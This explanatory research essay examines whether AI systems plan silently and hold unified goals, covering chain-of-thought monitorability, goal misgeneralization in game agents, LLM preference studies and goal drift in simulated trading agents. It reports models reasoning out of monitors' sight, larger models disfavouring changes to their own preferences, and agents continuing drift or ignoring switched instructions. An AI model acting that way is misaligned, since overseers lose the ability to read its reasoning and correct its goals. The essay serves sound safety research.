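*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that recent frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that in the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while earlier models had solved only 6-minute problems. In research at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that better pretraining and some changes to network architecture improve this ability.

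Current models may still do most of their planning in text that people can read, but they need to less and less. Planning a week of work silently is different from working out a proof silently, and long tasks still produce a lot of text for people to check. However, a model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics in its activations could probably also choose between several courses of action there, then write down only the reasons for the one it chose.

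### Gradual or sudden growth

Most signs of latent planning strengthen gradually as models get larger. The Qwen models' success with "an" rises steadily from 1.7 to 14 billion weights, and rhymes become easier to decode. Maar and colleagues find weak planning even at 1 billion weights. Models also develop the ability to steer towards a word before the ability to prepare for it.

In Gemma-3, the effect of copying activations at the line break seems to appear more suddenly. It was absent in the models with 4 and 12 billion weights and large in the one with 27 billion. But there is no model between 12 and 27 billion, so a gradual rise could look the same. Size also doesn't fully explain the effect, because the Llama model with 70 billion weights doesn't show it, while Maar and colleagues found it in Gemma2 9B, a smaller model from an earlier generation.

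Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a network acquires it one task at a time, and only after it has exhausted simpler ways to reduce its loss. They found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry a rhyme also contribute little when the model answers questions. These findings look more like the collection of separate habits Schmied describes than like general-purpose search, although tasks this narrow may never require a general procedure.

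Some researchers suspect that pretraining puts limited pressure on a model to plan, because the training text supplies "an" before "accountant" even if the model would have written "a". Reinforcement learning may put more pressure on the model to plan. The evidence on later training is mixed so far. Qwen models with further training did much better than their pretrained versions at choosing between "is" and "are", but slightly worse at choosing between "a" and "an".

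These studies compare finished models. None of them followed one language model through training, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network, so they don't show whether planning appears gradually or suddenly during training. The models are also far smaller than the strongest ones of 2026, for which the nearest evidence concerns silent reasoning in general. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that this ability rises consistently as pretrained models get better at predicting text, which suggests steady growth. The step from 6-minute to 40-minute problems is larger than steady growth might suggest, but GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each word and so can do more computation before it writes anything. Testing whether it uses this extra computation to plan would require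 interventions like Hanna and Ameisen's, which few researchers outside the companies have the tools to carry out even on models with more than 8 billion weights.

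## Whether goals become unified as systems grow more capable

A system that plans well could pursue one goal, several goals in turn, or whatever goal it was last given. Ruthenis expects a planner to merge the goals it infers from its heuristics, so a more capable system should pursue fewer goals and apply them in more kinds of situation. Turner and Pope expect several values to survive, each active in particular contexts. If agency comes from imitation, a language model's goals are those of the character it plays. They should be about as consistent as that character, and change if the text starts to suggest a different one. Mallen and Shlegeris's selection model allows anything from a single desire for reward to a kludge of narrow drives.

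An AI system may also have no stable goal. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" theory, which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently and in ways that fit a single goal less well. The accounts differ most on what happens as ability grows, so a trend across systems of increasing ability is better evidence than one system observed at one time.

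### The coin and the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character runs from left to right past enemies and gaps to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents still dodged enemies and cleared gaps, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

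In goal misgeneralization, an agent pursues the wrong goal. To distinguish such an agent from a broken one, Langosco and colleagues ask whether the pursuit of some goal explains its path better than an arbitrary rule does. In a small grid, a policy that kept going to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being an agent by this measure, compared with 7% for a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random everywhere else. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

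When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed far fewer coins in the test. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the level.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough to correct an agent's goal. If the coin is away from the end in one level out of 1,000, an agent that always runs right misses it there, but its average reward falls only from 10 to 9.99, so training puts little pressure on the agent to change. The paper proposes training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible agent, such as the exceptional level, where the shortfall is the full 10 points. This provably prevents the problem under idealized training,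 but in experiments it reduced the problem without eliminating it.

Ruthenis can read the CoinRun system as pursuing a stand-in for reward. But a system can run right without a plan or a represented goal, and Langosco and colleagues write that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. They also found that two parts of the system had learned different stand-ins. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates future reward to help train the actor. The critic gave its highest estimates beside the end wall, with or without a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Training had therefore not given the whole system one objective, although the critic does not affect the moves once training ends.

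Another of their games is harder to fit with value compilation. The agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory display. A planner that had worked out what keys are for would have stopped collecting them once it had enough. A shard for keys seems to explain the behaviour better, though Ruthenis could answer that this network never developed a planner.

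### The cheese and the corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a project Turner supervised, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internal workings of one of Langosco's other agents. It had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner.

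The choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two separate, always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of those distances, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, still helped predict the choice after the researchers accounted for the number of steps along the path.

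This is similar to the test with a photograph of a games console, which changes a cue without changing what the robot can achieve. Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away in two mazes, but in one it is just behind a wall, so it looks close. An agent with a fixed trade-off between cheese and corner would decide based on the number of steps. This network was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was visually close, as shard theory would predict.

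Mini and colleagues then found 11 channels in a middle layer that track where the cheese is. When they replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 also often made the network head for the matching spot in the maze, though this worked less well for spots far from the route to the corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

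The two attractions could also be adjusted separately. Subtracting the difference that cheese makes to the activations made the network less likely to go to the cheese, and adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to go to the corner. Doing both at once had both effects. However, adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, so these vectors do not simply strengthen an attraction when added and weaken it when subtracted.

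The results support shard theory's description of this network better than they support its forecast for advanced systems. The network has no memory from one move to the next and little opportunity to reflect on conflicts between its goals. Ruthenis expects a system at this stage to be a collection of heuristics. He still needs evidence that the goals of reaching the cheese and the corner would merge into something more general if the network learned to plan. A maze-solver that has already been trained can't provide that evidence.

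### More consistent preferences in larger models

Language models let researchers compare systems of very different ability. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 500 that included receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10%. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, because models may favour whichever option comes first, and treated the combined answers as the probability that a model prefers one outcome to the other.

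They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers. The fitted probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts the gap between the utilities into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. The better one set of utilities predicts all the choices, the more consistent the preferences are.

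Larger models' preferences fitted a utility function better and were less likely to be circular. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models. Probes also predicted the utilities more accurately from the activations of larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

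Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. Some of the values are disturbing: for example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also less likely to choose outcomes in which their own preferences would change.

But consistency isn't evidence of a single goal, since one ranking can cover hundreds of separate values. One of the study's own results also fits poorly with a stable goal. When choosing between money now and money later, larger models discounted the future hyperbolically, as people tend to. A simple version values an amount A that arrives in n months at

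A / (1 + kn)

If k is 0.2, $1,150 next month counts as only $958 now, so $1,000 now is worth more. A year earlier, the same two payments count as $294 for the $1,000 and $319 for the $1,150, so the later one is worth more. An agent that kept to this formula would plan to wait for the $1,150, then change its mind and take the $1,000 when the time came.

The consistency may come from a character the models have learned. Larger models' preferences also became more similar to each other, which the researchers attribute to overlapping pretraining data. Their preferences would converge in this way if each model had learned much the same helpful assistant character from much the same text.

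### Whether stated preferences guide behaviour

A common criticism is that such preferences depend on how the question is asked. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raised this about surveys of models' cultural values. It found significant limitations in these surveys, which often don't systematically check whether the results come from the model or from the design of the test. Averaging over the order of the options, as Mazeika and colleagues did, can also hide instability, since a model that always answers "A" will appear indifferent between all the options.

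Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this. They repeated the questions for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasings and labels, and after long passages of software code. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated, which is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable under superficial changes. But many individual choices could still flip even when the correlation across hundreds of outcomes is high.

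Results from 2026 raise the more serious doubt that the rankings may not affect what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether models would do better work when offered an outcome they appeared to prefer as a reward. None reliably did, although the quality of their answers did respond to other cues. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* found that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty described its later actions much better than its stated preferences did.

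Models are also inconsistent when they put numbers on preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) studied models' estimates of what a person would pay for things. If the person would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, a fair payment for swapping the mug for the pen is $7. The models' answers aren't consistent in this way, so no single utility function could faithfully summarize them. These are judgments about someone else's preferences, so they are weaker evidence about a model's own goals.

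An agent whose goals have merged should show the same priorities whether it is answering a question, setting a price or doing a job. So far, models have been most consistent when answering questions, which doesn't require them to give anything up.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested Sohl-Dickstein's theory by looking at how models fail. A model that pursues the wrong goal should keep going wrong in the same direction, while a model with no stable goal should go wrong differently each time. They gave each model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

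error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how far individual results scatter around the average. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose two agents are each meant to stop at a coin 10 squares from the start. The first stops at squares 14, 14, 16 and 16 in four attempts. Its average is 15, so bias² is 25, the variance is 1, and incoherence is 1/26, or about 4%. The second stops at 6, 8, 14 and 16. Its average is 11, so bias² is 1, the variance is 17, and incoherence is 17/18, or about 94%. The second agent has the smaller total error (18 versus 26), but almost all of it comes from inconsistency.

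Hägele and colleagues used versions of this measure on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. In every setting, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the less consistent its failures were. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, though about as accurate. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

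The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. A larger reasoning budget usually reduced incoherence slightly. Averaging several answers reduced it more, since averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it can't undo an action and try again.

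The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that learning the right target can be easier than pursuing it reliably over many steps. This experiment is the closest the study comes to the question of mesa-optimizers.

Hägele and colleagues predict from this that advanced AI will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue the wrong goal. Their measurements don't fully support this prediction. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes steadier. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. Wrong answers to science questions may also reflect missing knowledge more than missing goals. And a system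 with one fixed goal could still fail in many ways, as a chess player who always wants to win can lose many different games.

The tasks also had clear correct answers and, in the researchers' view, no serious flaws in what training rewarded. They accept that when the training objective differs from what developers intended, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. Anthropic's deliberately trained reward-seeker is an example of such a mismatch. The study is good evidence that the models of 2025 often failed without any consistent direction, but weaker evidence about systems whose training rewards the wrong thing.

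### Whether goals last through long tasks

A single goal that governs everything would also have to persist over time. Researchers have mostly studied whether agents keep to goals that someone assigns them. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. The agents then received emails and news stories that pressured them to pursue the other goal but did not order them to switch.

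All four models drifted from their goals to some degree. Stating the goal more firmly reduced the drift considerably, and the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Arike and colleagues found that drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the earlier text.

In Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, newer models did much better.

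 They measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total money

so an agent with 80% of its money in the right shares scores 0.2. Under the original kind of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero for 30 rounds.

The result changed when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini partway through and could see its drifting decisions in their context. Several continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered. In another test, the researchers switched the instructions from profit to emissions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched.

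This fits the imitation account well. A transcript in which an agent ignores its instructions is evidence about what kind of agent it is, and a model that continues the transcript may continue the character. Shard theory can also explain it, because the context could activate a different value. It is harder to explain if the models had one lasting goal and followed instructions only as a means to it. But some of the apparent drift came from ambiguous instructions, because GPT-5 mini kept to its goal much better when the instructions told it to also reinvest the shares it already held.

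Late-2026 agents keep to assigned goals for hours when nobody is pressing them to change. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built three-dimensional games from an empty folder, typically over 2.6 to 7.9 hours and around 1,000 model calls. A language model reviewed steps sampled from each quarter of a run and judged that 96% to 100% of those by GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 still served the task, even though the agents' context had been condensed several times.

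Their plans were less fixed than their goals. On the largest projects, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's steps that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% by the last quarter, though all its steps still served the task. Bai and colleagues consider this sensible adaptation. However, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), there is no agreed criterion for separating drift from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence arrives. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, also warns that condensing an agent's context can silently remove constraints it was supposed to follow.

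Philosophers distinguish an intention from a desire partly by its persistence. Someone who intends to catch a train keeps that intention by default until they have a reason to reconsider, even if they have no lasting interest in trains. The game-building agents show something like this persistence, but these tests don't measure whether the agents have any aim that would outlast the task.

### Goals and planning in separate parts

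The accounts mostly assume that one network holds the goals and makes the plans, as a person does. An agent needs goals, an understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act, but different components can supply them. When a patient is in a coma, a doctor makes and carries out plans based on the patient's wishes. A board decides what to do for a company, and the company's employees do it. People can also plan how to achieve goals they don't share, as when they work out how a burglar would get into their house.

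The game-building system already divides the work this way. Its goal comes from a written specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words. One agent turns the specification into a blueprint, and another builds and tests the game with help from other agents. Developers could give the system a different goal by replacing the specification, without retraining any of the models.

A unified agent is only one possible design. A system can also be split into parts, but this doesn't guarantee that the planning component is neutral. Training might give it aims that distort its plans, as an adviser with a conflict of interest might recommend what suits them. Splitting a system up also takes effort, because each part has to receive the information it needs, and the parts can interact in ways that cause problems even if none of them has a bad goal. The whole system may still behave like a single agent, as companies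 often do.

Ruthenis's argument depends on where the pressure to merge goals falls. A planner that receives one clear goal from a document has less need to reconstruct a goal from its own heuristics, but a vague document, such as a request to "be helpful", leaves gaps that the planner has to fill, and its learned values are the obvious source.

### Following one system through training

Bush and colleagues followed planning through training but did not look for changes in goals. Mini and colleagues studied several goals, but in a network that had already been trained and may not have planned at all. The most useful experiment would follow both goals and planning in one system from the start of training.

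The cave with lamp oil and torches would make a suitable game. Reward would depend on keeping the cave at a certain brightness, and the levels would vary enough that fixed reactions often failed. Training would never include fog or daylight. Researchers would save copies of the network at regular intervals and do three things with each copy:

1. Find its plans and alter them, to measure how much they control its moves.
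2. Find its representations of oil, torches and brightness, and alter each one to see what the network then collects.
3. Run it many times in unfamiliar caves, including foggy ones, sunlit ones and ones with a picture of a torch on the wall.

| If the network has | In fog or daylight | Near a picture of a torch | When researchers repeat a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged goal | It collects more in fog and nothing in daylight. | It ignores the picture once it knows that the picture gives no light. | It takes different routes to the same brightness. |
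| Context-bound values | It keeps collecting roughly its usual supplies. | The picture can draw it off course. | It changes its priorities when the cues change. |
| A character's traits | It does what that kind of player would do. | The effect depends on the character. | It behaves differently after signs that another player is in control. |
| No stable goal | Its supplies follow no consistent pattern. | Its response varies. | The results scatter, and more so on longer levels. |

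Ruthenis's account predicts that separate goals for oil and torches form first and merge as the planner gains control, so the timing would matter as much as the final result. If the planner took over most decisions and the two goals stayed separate, even though the network clearly represented brightness, that would be strong evidence for shard theory. To test the imitation account, researchers would train a second network that had first learned to predict recordings of human players and compare it with one that had never seen any.

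The network might also fail to collect more supplies in fog because it doesn't correctly predict how much fog lowers the brightness, so the researchers would need to check that prediction before drawing conclusions about its goals. They would also need to distinguish a desire for light from a desire for reward, for example with a few test levels where a visible score rises as the cave gets darker.

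Ruthenis could fairly object that a network small enough to examine this closely might never become capable enough for its goals to merge. Researchers should therefore try the same approach on language models, where Højmark and colleagues have already measured how beliefs about reward gained influence over successive versions of one model. Testing those versions for planning and context-bound goals as well would show whether all three develop together. This would require access to the intermediate versions of a frontier model, which developers seldom release.
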